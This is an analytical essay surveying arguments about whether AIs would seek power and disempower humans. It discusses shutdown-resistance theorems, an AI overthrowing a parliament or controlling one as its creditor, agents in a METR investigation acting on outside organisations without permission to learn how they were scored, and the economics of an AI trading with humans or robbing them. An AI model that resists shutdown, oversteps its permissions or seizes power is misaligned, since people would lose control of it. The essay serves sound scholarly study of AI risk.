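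It is also hard to know how much of Moltbook the agents wrote unprompted. Most have an owner who can tell them what to post, and *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says only that the agents "may operate autonomously". The security company Wiz reported that an exposed Moltbook database had revealed millions of API keys, the codes that identify an agent to the site. Its report, cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), calls Moltbook a network "any human can control". Anyone with an agent's key could presumably have posted in its name. A striking Moltbook post is therefore weak evidence of AI preferences unless someone can establish who wrote it.

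### Whether the preferences would last

Present models are much closer to human concerns than the theorem-prover is. They know what people value and mostly act accordingly. Thorstad counts that knowledge against the arguments for power-seeking. If superintelligence were developed from systems like these, it would be odd to assume it would start with no interest in people. Training on human writing could give it a preference for functioning courts or honest elections as easily as one for clean water.

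One reason for doubt is that a language model that has learned to predict all kinds of writing can write as many different characters, such as a judge or a warlord. Training for helpfulness makes it usually write as an obliging assistant, and researchers mainly measure this assistant's preferences. The assistant's concern for people may also depend on their being its users. An AI that wanted only to satisfy requests would help one person draft a constitution and another abolish it, and it might lose interest in both of them once it no longer had users.

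Further training can also change a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, using profiles drawn from American census data, and trained a model to share the assembly's choices. The model's political bias shrank, even on questions outside the training. Developers could presumably use the same method to strengthen a concern for human institutions, but training for another purpose could unintentionally weaken it. If developers rely more on problems that a computer can mark, such as proofs and programs, human judgement will play a smaller part in shaping the model.

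The trends with model size are mixed. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more averse than smaller ones to gaining power by force. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed later, and this reluctance would protect bad values as much as good ones. Both results rest on the models' stated preferences, and a more capable model is better at working out which answer its developers want.

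How agents treat institutions in practice may reveal more than their answers to a questionnaire. In 2026 agents under test acted on outside organisations without permission. METR, which evaluates AI models, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the main motive in one case was to understand how the test was scored. Such actions are hard to reconcile with Heylighen's confidence that a model will not take an intermediate step its training texts would condemn. There is also no sign that the agents in that case found the organisation interesting in itself. If METR is right, they attended to it because it might hold information about their score, and would have had no reason to do so if the scoring had been explained at the start. The theorem-prover would likewise attend to a power company only as a means to its goal.

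## Formal models of power-seeking and what they imply for human institutions

Questionnaires and tests give uncertain evidence about what present models want, and a superintelligence might want something quite different. Some researchers have therefore tried to work out mathematically how an agent would behave without knowing much about its final goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare this to predicting a game against a far stronger chess program, where you can be confident that the program will win even though you can't tell what its next move will be. They think we can similarly predict that a superintelligence will gather resources even if we can't foresee its plans.

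### An agent that is indifferent to one region

In the model that Benson-Tilsen and Soares published in 2016, the universe consists of separate regions, and a single agent acts in all of them. Each region is in some state, and the agent's action there determines the next state. The agent also has a stock of resources, such as energy, matter or technology, which it divides among the regions at each step. More resources make more actions possible. The agent's utility is the sum of what it gets from the final state of each region:

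*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

The agent chooses the plan that makes this total highest. If *U*₂ is the same for every state of region 2, the agent is indifferent to region 2 and will act there only to get resources it can use elsewhere.

Suppose region 1 is a desert where the theorem-prover keeps its computers, and region 2 is a valley containing a small country with its own parliament. The AI will strip the valley under three conditions:

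- It is indifferent to the state of the valley.
- It has a plan for the valley that pays for itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a "cheap lunch", meaning a plan that borrows resources the agent isn't using, gives them all back and produces something extra. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make and later repay it.
- The extra resources let it do something in the desert that it values and could not otherwise do.

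Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region it has been leaving alone, it never loses utility by taking actions there that yield more resources than they use. Suppose an AI cares only about proving theorems and could strip a valley for energy. If it has no use for more energy, it does equally well whether it strips the valley or spares it. If more energy would let it prove more theorems, it does strictly better by stripping the valley.

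Suppose the AI has 100 units of energy, and each unit yields 10 theorems. If it leaves the valley alone, it proves 1,000 theorems. Covering the valley with solar panels ties up 20 units for a while, then returns those 20 and another 50. The AI then has 150 units and can prove 1,500 theorems, so it covers the valley. More resources in the desert would not save the country, because the valley would still add 500 theorems. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use this argument to answer Frank Tipler's claim, similar to Schmidhuber's, that resources are so plentiful that powerful agents will leave humanity alone.

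The result changes if the people in the valley fight back. Suppose the AI would win, but the conflict would destroy 60 units of its energy. It would gain 50 units and lose 60, ending up with 90 units and 900 theorems. It therefore leaves the valley alone, though it cares no more about the people than before. A conflict that cost less than 50 units would still be worth it. If the country were willing to sell the AI 20 units more than it asked in return, the AI would fight only if the conflict cost less than 30. (A war that uses up resources for good isn't a cheap lunch, so the proof doesn't apply to it, and the agent just compares the totals.)

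Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that a region may be unsafe even if the agent values its state. Suppose the theorem-prover's makers had taught it to value an intact valley as much as 400 theorems. If it met no resistance, it would still take the valley, because it would gain 500 theorems by doing so.

In this model, people are only part of the valley's state, not agents, so the example had to represent their resistance as resources the AI must use up. The valley also can't affect the desert, except through the resources the AI sends in and gets back. This leaves out much of what institutions do. A real court could punish a theft in the valley by freezing the AI's bank account, and a real government could bomb its computers. Adding these possibilities would make the valley harder to take but would also give the AI a reason, unrelated to energy, to disarm the country. Benson-Tilsen and Soares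 accept that the real world has no such sharp boundaries between regions.

### Counting the futures an agent can reach

Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), assume less about what the agent wants. They look for choices that would suit most of the goals it might have. Thorstad gives a simplified account of their model, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. It values later rewards less, multiplying them by a factor *γ* between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. The power of a state *s* is a measure of how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the rewards it might have:

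Power(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*\*(*s*) is the total reward from following the best plan that starts in *s*. Turner and colleagues subtract *R*(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can't change it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step, which keeps the figure finite when the agent gives distant rewards almost as much weight as near ones.

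Suppose an AI's engineers are about to switch it off. If it lets them, its end state is "off". If it stops them, it can later settle permanently into any of three other end states: proving theorems, designing bridges or teaching people mathematics. Only the end state matters to the AI, and we have no idea which it prefers, so we draw a reward for each of the four independently from the same continuous distribution. Each is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four require the AI to keep running, so stopping the engineers is best for the AI with probability 3/4. If it could settle into 99 states instead of three, the probability would be 99/100.

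We can also calculate the power of each branch. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, "off" has an average reward of 1/2, while the best of the other three rewards averages 3/4. The 3/4 average equals the probability in the last paragraph because, with an even spread, the chance that "off" has a reward below a given number between 0 and 1 is that number. With a different continuous distribution, the probability would still be 3/4, but the power figures could change.

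Turner and colleagues' general result does not assume that rewards are independent. An AI that gives "off" a reward of 10 and the other three end states rewards of 3, 2 and 1 would let the engineers switch it off. But there are 24 ways to assign those four rewards to the four states, and only 6 put the 10 on "off". The other 18 put it on a state in which the AI is running, so an AI would resist being switched off under three quarters of the assignments.

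One branch contains a copy of another if, after we relabel some states, every course of events available in the smaller branch is also available in the larger. Turner and colleagues prove that in this case at least as many reshufflings give the larger branch more power as give it less, whatever the value of *γ* and whatever we believe about the agent's rewards. If no other choice leads into either branch, entering the larger one also tends to be the best choice in the same sense. An AI that is off has only one possible future, so any branch in which it could do several things and stay with any of them contains a copy of being off.

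"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures that far-sighted agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of any other agents around them. The paper does not prove this, and its theorems cover only the options of a single agent, with no other agents it could take resources from.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind conflate three claims. The first, which may be true, is that power would help an agent achieve a very wide range of final goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue power. This doesn't follow from the first, because agents have more than one goal and won't sacrifice all the others for power. The third, which is much stronger, is that they would pursue power so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Very few people try to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly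 because most find the prospect unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power need not destroy all its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about people in other states.

The theorem-prover would not reconsider in this way, so a lot depends on how closely a real AI would resemble it. Thorstad accepts that AIs can learn the wrong goals. One simple agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. But he doubts that a system trained on nearly all of human knowledge would go wrong so badly. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, and gave good moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands what people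 would object to, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do, because a system that understood the objection without caring about it could give the same answer.

Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues' results are mainly about resisting shutdown. An AI determined to disempower humanity would presumably resist shutdown, but this doesn't show that an AI would want to disempower humanity. And power in their sense is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an AI might want that in order to save the whales. This seems right as a reply to arguments about catastrophe, but the result about shutdown still matters for institutions, because courts, regulators and company boards can order one. An AI that wanted to save the whales would have as much reason as the theorem-prover to get such an order overturned.

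He also objects to how the states are counted. Suppose engineers replace the "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states that the AI can never leave. In one state it counts sheep in twos, in another it counts them in threes, and so on. If Dreamland has nine such states, and the AI could settle into only three by staying outside, then by the earlier reasoning Dreamland is the best choice with probability 9/12, or 3/4 again, so most AIs should enter it. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make AIs harmless. If they wouldn't, because any intelligent AI would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of states on a branch is weak evidence of whether an AI would choose it.

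Defenders of the theorem could reply that two states should count separately only if they differ in a way that goals are likely to be about. Energy and metal can be made into computers, bridges or schools, which differ much more than two ways of counting sheep. This reply is sensible, but it requires some knowledge of what AIs are likely to want, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to require none.

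Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a particular agent by reshuffling its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those numbers, 18 make a crime the best option, the same proportion as for the AI and its off switch. But it isn't luck that he helps her, because his upbringing didn't pick one of the 24 arrangements at random, and an AI's training won't pick at random either.

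The theorem is about random goals, so it tells us what to expect from an AI whose goals nobody has influenced. It can't settle the dispute, which is about how far training moves an AI from that starting point. Training doesn't instill exactly the intended values, and institutions require more accuracy than everyday kindness does, because an AI could be kind to everyone it met and still have learned the wrong view about who should be able to overrule it.

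### Agents with random desires

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and finds that little follows. He assumes that how much the AI likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes another, and that we have no reason to expect it to favour any particular outcome. For any two acts, such as paying the power company and seizing the grid, the AI is then exactly as likely to prefer the first as the second.

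This result is consistent with the 3/4 in the earlier example, though the two may seem to conflict. The AI facing its engineers has four complete plans: be off, or stay on and then prove theorems, design bridges or teach. In any pair of these plans, each is equally likely to be the better one. Staying on is more likely to be the best choice than being off because three of the four plans begin that way.

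Gallow does find that random desires make some kinds of act more likely than others. He identifies three such biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards acts that leave more choices open later. Suppose an AI can choose between one certain outcome and two gambles, each a coin toss between two further outcomes. A gamble's value is the average of two results, so it is less likely to be extremely good or bad. If the AI's desires follow a normal distribution, it will choose the certain outcome about 37 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if it had no bias.

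Gallow concludes that such biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's fears about superintelligence. One of the three, the bias towards preserving one's goals, is in dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. The other two could be good or bad for human institutions. An AI that wanted to leave less to chance might support reliable courts, because they make it easier to predict how its contracts will be enforced. It might also abolish elections, because it can't be sure who will win. As for keeping choices open, Thorstad notes Gallow's argument that disempowering people could remove some of the AI's choices by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

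Gallow's result depends heavily on the assumption that an AI's desires for different outcomes are unrelated. On that assumption, an AI that loves a world with 1,000 proved theorems is no more likely than any other AI to love a world with 1,001, so almost no AI would simply want more of something. But companies want AIs that earn more money or solve more problems, and an AI with such a goal would have a much stronger reason to gather resources than the average agent in Gallow's model. His result is therefore a good reply to anyone who predicts a catastrophe from random desires alone, but it is less reassuring about the AIs that people are likely to build.

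### When power-seeking is the default

Tarsney answers both Gallow and Thorstad, and defends what he calls the kernel of truth in instrumental convergence. In his model, an agent chooses among lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every possible outcome. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. If one option makes available every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept some loss or risk to get it.

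Survival is a simple example. A destroyed agent gets only the lottery that follows from doing nothing. An agent that survives can usually get nearly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can also do many other things. Free information is similar, because an agent that learns something can always act as if it hadn't. Tarsney admits that most real options open some possibilities and close others.

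He then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to take. We can adapt his proof to a parliament that is about to pass one of four bills on data centres. An AI can gain either a veto or the help of a friendly minister. The veto would let it block any one bill, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance of passing. The minister would raise the chance of one bill to 1/2 and leave the others with 1/6 each. An AI that objects to only one bill should prefer the veto, because it is then certain to get an acceptable law, compared with a 5/6 chance with the minister. An AI that needs one particular bill should prefer the minister, who gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. Unless we know something about the AI's goals, we can't say which kind of influence it would seek.

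The difficulty disappears as an AI approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An AI with absolute power over the parliament would have no use for either the veto or the minister. Tarsney thinks most agents would find near-absolute power tempting, unless they expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. So power-seeking comes closest to being the default when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In a world with many strong actors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other attractive options, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what an AI will do.

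If this is right, human institutions affect how far the theorems apply to the real world. Armies, courts and competing companies can keep any one AI from gaining near-absolute power. The harder such power is to get, the more an AI's behaviour depends on its particular goals, and the more its training matters.

An AI might also dislike seeking power. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about its goals, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so on average the tendency towards power remains. Developers will try to make the dislike more likely. Tarsney takes no firm view on how well they will succeed, but points out that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligence seeks power would be plenty to worry about.

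### Which losses of human power an AI would need

An AI could gain power without anyone else losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all too meek to object to each other's suggestions. Each therefore has absolute power over the toppings. They become rivals for power only if they want different toppings and refuse to give way.

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, explains this by separating power *to* do things from power *over* people. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and can do more than before, and the cured patients can do more too. Arguments from instrumental convergence are about power to do things, so they don't by themselves show that people would lose power as AIs gained it. Bales describes three ways people could lose power.

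- Domination means that AIs have illegitimate power over people. Bales is mainly concerned with cases where they use it, for example by forcing people to work.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good lives for themselves, for instance because they can no longer get food and shelter.
- Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over how civilisation develops.

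An AI that wanted power in general would not need any of these as an end in itself. Whether it would bring them about depends on what it wanted the power for and what obstacles it faced.

Domination would be useful to an AI if people could do valuable work for it or might threaten it. Bales points out that this holds only in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A weak AI couldn't control people, and a very strong one might not need their labour or be threatened by their resistance. An AI could pass through the zone quickly, or the zone might not exist. Even inside it, an AI would need force only if force worked better than paying people. Bales thinks it often might not, because people would use any AIs they still controlled to fight back, and could ally with some AIs against others.

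If the theorem-proving AI paid people to work, philosophers would disagree about whether it dominated them. On one view, power over someone is domination unless it is used for that person's benefit. The AI would then dominate even its best-paid employees, since it pays them only to get more theorems. On another view, the AI would not dominate employees who benefited, whatever its reason for paying them.

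Incapacitation does not require a Goldilocks zone. An AI that covered all the world's farmland with computers would starve people whether or not they were useful or dangerous. But it would want that much land only if its goals were very ambitious. Bales contrasts an AI that tries to make as much money as it can, by any means and over any period, with one that only has to advise on a single share purchase within the next minute. The second has no use for farmland. The theorem-prover is like the money-making AI, because there are always more theorems to prove.

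Disenfranchisement also depends mainly on ambitious goals, but it could happen while people lived well and nobody gave them orders. One of Bales's examples is a future in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Parliaments would still pass laws, but only for a tiny part of civilisation. If Schmidhuber's forecast came true, the result would probably be similar. Bales accepts that some people would not call this disempowerment, since humanity could still flourish.

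Of the three, disenfranchisement seems the hardest for a very ambitious AI to avoid causing. It could do without human labour, and it could leave people enough land and energy to live on. But an AI with near-absolute power would decide how civilisation develops, even if people wanted something different. It could leave them some influence only by accepting less power or by caring about what they want.

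Bales doubts that AIs will seek power insatiably. He accepts that the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong if AIs are as capable and ambitious as Yudkowsky and Bostrom imagine, but he thinks the arguments for expecting such AIs are speculative.

### Working through institutions or around them

Money is the usual example of power in these discussions, but it gives an AI power only where people accept it. An AI with a billion dollars on deposit depends on the bank, on the courts that enforce its contracts and on a state whose currency still buys things. Destroying them would destroy its own wealth. Sunlight and iron ore, by contrast, are useful whether or not any court recognises the AI's right to them. An AI whose power consists mainly of money, patents and permits therefore has a strong instrumental interest in human institutions, and it loses much of that interest as it gains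 direct control of energy, factories and land.

Suppose that 40 of the valley's 50 units of energy come from an old hydroelectric plant, which only the local company's engineers know how to run, and 10 come from open land. If the AI signs a contract with the company, it gets 25 units. If it seizes the valley, the engineers leave and it gets only 10, less whatever it loses in the fighting, so it signs the contract. Some years later, it has learned to run the plant without the engineers. Seizing the valley would now bring in all 50 units. The AI therefore does better by force if it loses fewer than 25 units in the fighting, even though its goal hasn't changed and the company may have kept every promise it made.

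A version of Turner and colleagues' model shows how much it matters whether an institution can stop the AI. Suppose the AI has escaped its engineers, but a parliament could still order a shutdown. Overthrowing the parliament would make the AI safe, but would wreck the country's schools, leaving it able to prove theorems or design bridges but not to teach. If the rewards are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, the better of the two remaining options averages 2/3. If the AI leaves the parliament in place, it has all three options, worth 3/4 on average, but with probability *q* the parliament switches it off and it gets an average of only 1/2. Its power is then

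3/4 × (1 − *q*) + 1/2 × *q* = 3/4 − *q*/4

This is more than 2/3 as long as *q* is below 1/3. On average over possible goals, then, an AI would keep more power by sparing a parliament that was fairly unlikely to shut it down. It would have more reason to overthrow a parliament that was more likely to do so. But individual AIs could differ greatly from this average. The theorem-prover has no use for schools, so it would overthrow the parliament even if *q* were one in a million, unless the attempt was risky or took a lot of resources.

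It would usually be both, because states have armies and allies. Bales suggests that if people had destructive enough weapons, and could still use them after an attack, even a purely self-interested AI might leave them enough of the Earth to live well. In the valley example, the weapons would raise the losses from conflict to 60 units. They would protect people only as long as the AI had no defence against them, so the AI would have a reason to look for one.

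People can also lose power to an AI that works entirely through their institutions. Bales mentions critics who say that the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and China's Belt and Road lending give some countries power over others without force. An AI that became a country's largest creditor could have similar power. It could refuse to renew its loans unless parliament cut the health service and approved more data centres. Members would still debate the budget and vote on it, knowing that the country would go bankrupt if they voted no.

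## Why people do not trade with ants, and whether AIs would trade with people

In the valley example, the AI signed a contract with the hydroelectric company because only the company's engineers could run the plant. Many people doubt that a superintelligence would need human skills for long. They reject the suggestion that it might trade with us on the grounds that we don't trade with ants, because ants have nothing we want, and if they did, we could just take it. Katja Grace (2023), who researches the future of AI, thinks this is wrong about ants.

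### Hiring an ant colony

Grace lists 19 jobs that ants could do for people, such as cleaning inside pipes and on the outside of tall buildings, digging a tunnel for a garden pipe, and looking for leaks inside a wall. Farmers have used ants against pests since about AD 400. People can't force ants to do most of this work, because attacking a nest would get them only dirt, dead ants and a little food.

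Grace also estimates a wage for the ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She raises this to $5 because foraging ants usually bring home more than they eat. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If stripping a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot takes three weeks, the colony moves about 70 grams a day. The floor of a small cafeteria probably collects less than 50 grams of crumbs, or one bread roll. So the colony could clean the floor for about $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States charges around $35 an hour. These figures are rough, but even if the floor were five times as dirty, four colonies could clean it for less than the price of one hour of a cleaner's time.

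Grace thinks we don't hire ants because we can't talk to them. We can't tell a colony which floor to clean or that it will get sugar in return, and an ant may not remember a promise for five minutes. One simple message would be enough to start trading. If ants understood that they would get a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house, both sides would gain. AIs and people can already talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't stop an AI from hiring people. Even if it had ideas no human could follow, it could still ask someone to mend a pump.

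Her critics point to animals that people can talk to a little. A shepherd can tell a sheepdog to fetch the flock, and the dog may save him a second shepherd's wages. It still gets little more than food and a kennel, because he decides where it lives and whether it breeds. Bargaining for better terms requires being able to refuse bad ones. Being able to talk could therefore make people useful to an AI without getting them much in return.

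Grace accepts that people may be worse placed than ants in one respect, because AIs may eventually be able to do everything we can, whereas ants can do many things we can't. She wonders whether AIs will want to trade with ants for longer than with us. But she expects people to keep some niche uses for a while, and she notes that someone with no skills can still be worth paying to get out of the way.

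### Designs and repairs

Economists have a more general reason to think a weaker party can find work. According to the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 designs or 10 repairs, while a person can make one design or one repair. Each repair takes the AI six minutes, in which it could have made 10 designs. The person gives up only one design to do a repair. If she does a repair for the AI in exchange for 5 designs, the AI can use the six minutes it saves to make 10 designs, give her 5 and be 5 better off. She ends the hour with 5 designs instead of the one she could have made herself.

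Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies the theory of comparative advantage to jobs. It argues that people will still have work because they and AIs face sufficiently different limits, time for people and computing power for AIs. Yudkowsky also accepts the theory. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he gives an example of two countries that make hotdogs and buns, in which trade saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26 and the less productive country five hours in 50. But he denies that the theory gives the stronger side any reason to leave the weaker side its land.

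The person also needs land and energy to live. Suppose the AI could use the land and energy that support her for that hour to run more computers and make another 20 designs. Trading with her gains it only 5, so it would be 15 designs better off every hour if it seized those resources instead. Forcing her to work for nothing would also gain it less than seizure, because a free repair saves it only 10 designs.

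She could lose her living without any violence. The AI will never pay more than 10 designs for a repair, because it gives up only 10 designs by doing the repair itself. If she rents her land and energy, the AI can offer the landlord up to 20 designs for the same hour, which she can't match. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that, in general, comparative advantage determines who should do which job, not how much anyone will get for it. She would be much safer if she owned the land, because she could live on it or rent it to the AI at a high price. But her living would then depend on whoever enforced her property rights, and hardly at all on her skill at repairs.

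The resources that keep her alive for an hour let her do one repair, but the AI could use them to do two. Her work is worth her keep if the AI would need more resources than she does to do the same job. That would be true if her upkeep were worth only 8 designs, and the AI would then do better by trading with her than by robbing her, as long as she charged less than 2 designs for a repair.

A human body runs on about 100 watts, but growing its food takes far more power. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person, and solar panels covering that much land would produce tens of kilowatts on average. Using the land to feed a good plumber still achieves much more than using it to power robots, because robots do her job badly or not at all, however much electricity they have. That would change once a robot could mend a boiler as well as she does on a few kilowatts.

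She is worse off if the AI becomes more capable. Suppose it becomes ten times as good at both jobs, so that it can make 1,000 designs or 100 repairs in an hour. A repair still takes it as long as making 10 designs, so it gains no more from trading with her than before. But it could now use her land and energy to make 200 designs instead of 20.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* has a more extreme example, in which an AI can make 500 cat videos with the energy a person uses to make one. If the person makes 100 a day, the same energy would give the AI 50,000. An AI that cared only about that day's videos might try to take the energy even if it had only one chance in fifty thousand of succeeding. This assumes that the AI would lose almost nothing if it failed, and one purpose of police and courts is to punish failed thefts. An AI will, according to the post, trade with people who already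 have such protection, but comparative advantage doesn't provide that protection.

Even an honest AI might not bother to trade with people. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* points out that people can adapt only so far, waste valuable materials and take time to deal with. Suppose an AI can do a repair in six minutes. If explaining the job to a person and checking her work took seven minutes, the AI would do the repair itself even if she worked for nothing.

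### Horses, cows and furs

Horses are a better comparison than ants, because people once employed them on a large scale. American farms had more than 25 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960. Horses were as strong as ever, but factories could make engines faster and more cheaply than farmers could raise foals, and cities rebuilt their streets for cars, which made horses less useful. People could have the same trouble in an economy that AIs had rearranged to suit themselves, where a clerk who worked as well as ever would be of little use to a firm whose other staff exchanged a thousand messages a second.

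Unlike the horses that cars replaced, people can own land and companies, and they can vote for governments that tax AI firms and share out the money. They could live well on that income even if nobody wanted their work. This difference matters, but it protects people only while something makes AIs respect property and pay taxes.

Soares uses cows to argue that an AI might do worse than ignore people. In *But why would the AI kill us?* he writes that people keep cows partly because they don't yet know how to turn the parts of a cow into something more useful. Laboratories are trying to grow meat without animals, and if they succeed, the number of cows could collapse. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

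The atoms in human bodies seem the least important part of Soares's argument, since they are mostly oxygen, carbon and hydrogen, which are easy to find elsewhere. The argument is stronger if it is about the farmland and electricity that people use, because the AI could give those to a robot that did more work. If Christiano is right that an AI would gain little by killing everyone, even a slight wish to keep people alive could outweigh the benefit of replacing them with a better trading partner.

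European colonists and Native Americans are a closer comparison still, because both sides could talk, bargain and keep promises. They traded on a huge scale, especially in furs and deerskins, and colonists in Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum, beads that Native Americans made from shells, as legal money. But the colonists also took Native Americans' land, and *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that Native Americans' labour was not necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on. A settler might buy furs from people for years and then want their hunting grounds for wheat, and his earlier purchases did not oblige him to let them keep the land.

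### What could make robbery a bad bargain

An AI might still trade if it would lose enough by fighting. But a fight happens once, and the gain from winning can last for a very long time. In the example with designs, seizure gains the AI 15 designs an hour, or 30,000 in a working year of 2,000 hours. If the AI loses 300,000 designs per person in the fight, it will make up the loss in ten years, which may not be long for an AI that never grows old.

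The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, argues that patience would make an AI gentler. He begins with an AI that wants zinc, which people own. It buys the zinc if their government can punish theft and would lose less by punishing it than by putting up with it. He then supposes that the AI is too strong for anyone to punish and that people have nowhere to flee. The AI can steal everything they have, which gets it *S* this year but only *s* in each later year, because people who expect to lose everything have little reason to mine. Or it can tax them and get *T* every year. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be the value it puts on a tonne next year compared with a tonne now. It will tax people if

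*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose the AI could either steal 100 tonnes of zinc this year and 20 in each later year, or collect 60 every year as tax. The condition is then 80*δ* ≥ 40, so the AI taxes people if it values next year's zinc at least half as much as this year's. Thompson calls such an AI a rational autocrat. It might pay for schools and hospitals because healthy, educated people mine more zinc. It might also commit to fixed tax rates and due process, because people invest more when they know what they can keep. An AI that didn't care about people could therefore still have a strong instrumental interest in their courts.

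All this depends on the zinc running short when people stop mining. If the AI had machines that could take over the mines and produce 80 tonnes a year, the condition would become 20*δ* ≥ 40, which is impossible because *δ* is less than 1, so the AI would steal however patient it was. A more patient AI would have more to gain, because it would put more weight on the extra 20 tonnes in each later year. Thompson expects people to go on mining because the AI would have better uses for its own time. This is the argument from comparative advantage, which fails if people use up resources worth more than their work.

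Thompson thinks people could bargain even with an AI that had only one chance to rob them. They could mine just enough for themselves, leaving nothing worth stealing, and promise more if the AI paid in advance. He bases this on research into bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule, who sometimes found it more profitable to pay in advance than to raid. But his model treats humanity as a single player. Real miners would have to hold back together, and the AI could offer each of them a fortune to mine more.

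People would be in a stronger position if several AIs wanted what they produced. Thompson shows that if people could move to a rival AI's territory, each AI would have a reason to take less of what people produced, to keep them from leaving. He accepts that the AIs might collude instead. The AIs would also have no reason to compete for people who used more than they produced.

An AI might also leave people's property alone to protect its reputation. Suppose it does business worth 1,000 units a year with other AIs and could gain 30 units a year by robbing a town. If the other AIs then trusted it less and demanded guarantees that cost it 5 per cent of that business, it would lose 50 units a year, which is more than it would gain from the robbery. Supporters of this argument add that every AI has an interest in secure property, because any of them could be robbed next.

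An AI that robbed people would lose the trust of other AIs only if they saw the robbery as a sign of how it might treat them, and they might not. European states often kept their agreements with one another while breaking treaties with Native Americans, and few bankers in London or Amsterdam refused to lend to them because of it. AIs might distinguish between robbing people and robbing AIs just as easily, especially if they could inspect each other's goals. That distinction would be harder to make if AIs and people held their property under the same laws, which is one reason some writers want to give AIs legal rights.

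### Whether AIs would need people to survive

Trade can make an AI richer, but an AI that depended on people couldn't keep going without them. In 2012 Kaj Sotala, who was writing an academic survey of responses to AI risk, asked readers of LessWrong for published arguments that AIs would always need something only humans have. He was certain he had heard the claim many times but had found it in only two sources. The novelist Samuel Butler had written in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. The philosopher John Lucas had argued that people can see the truth of certain mathematical statements, called Gödel sentences, that a given machine can never prove.

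If Lucas was right, even the theorem-prover might keep a few mathematicians to consult. But a person can be sure that a machine's Gödel sentence is true only if they know that the machine's rules never lead to a contradiction, and nobody could check that for a superintelligence. Readers also told Sotala about the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's suggestion that AIs might keep people as a backup, because people would build machines again if the existing ones were lost. But an AI could probably get a better backup by storing copies of itself in several places.

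Butler's argument is the most practical of the three and still applies. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped found, points out that if an AI killed everyone today, it would probably doom itself too, because people run the power plants.

This protection would end once AIs became what Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, calls self-sufficient. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* she describes AIs with their own mines, power plants, factories and chip plants, all run by robots. If a plague killed everyone, these AIs could still repair whatever broke and go on building more of themselves. In January 2026 she thought this was plausible within five to ten years. To meet her test, AIs would have to replace a great many people, from quarry workers to the engineers who keep chip-making machines clean.

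*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* includes a guess that robots might build such an economy in about a year, with chip plants the hardest part. This doesn't contradict Cotra, since AIs may need several more years before they can start. The post also predicts that the robot economy would grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy, and suggests that it would be hard to hide. An AI might therefore find it easier to build it openly, as a business. It would then need planning permission, investors and customers, and would have good reason to keep the authorities happy until it had finished.

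An AI might be able to do without people before it could make a new chip. Suppose it has a large store of chips and solar panels, and robots that can fit spare parts. If a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year, half will still work after six and a half years. The AI would have to learn to make chips before it ran out of them, but it wouldn't have to run a world economy on the day it lost its human workers. A bigger store would give it longer to learn.

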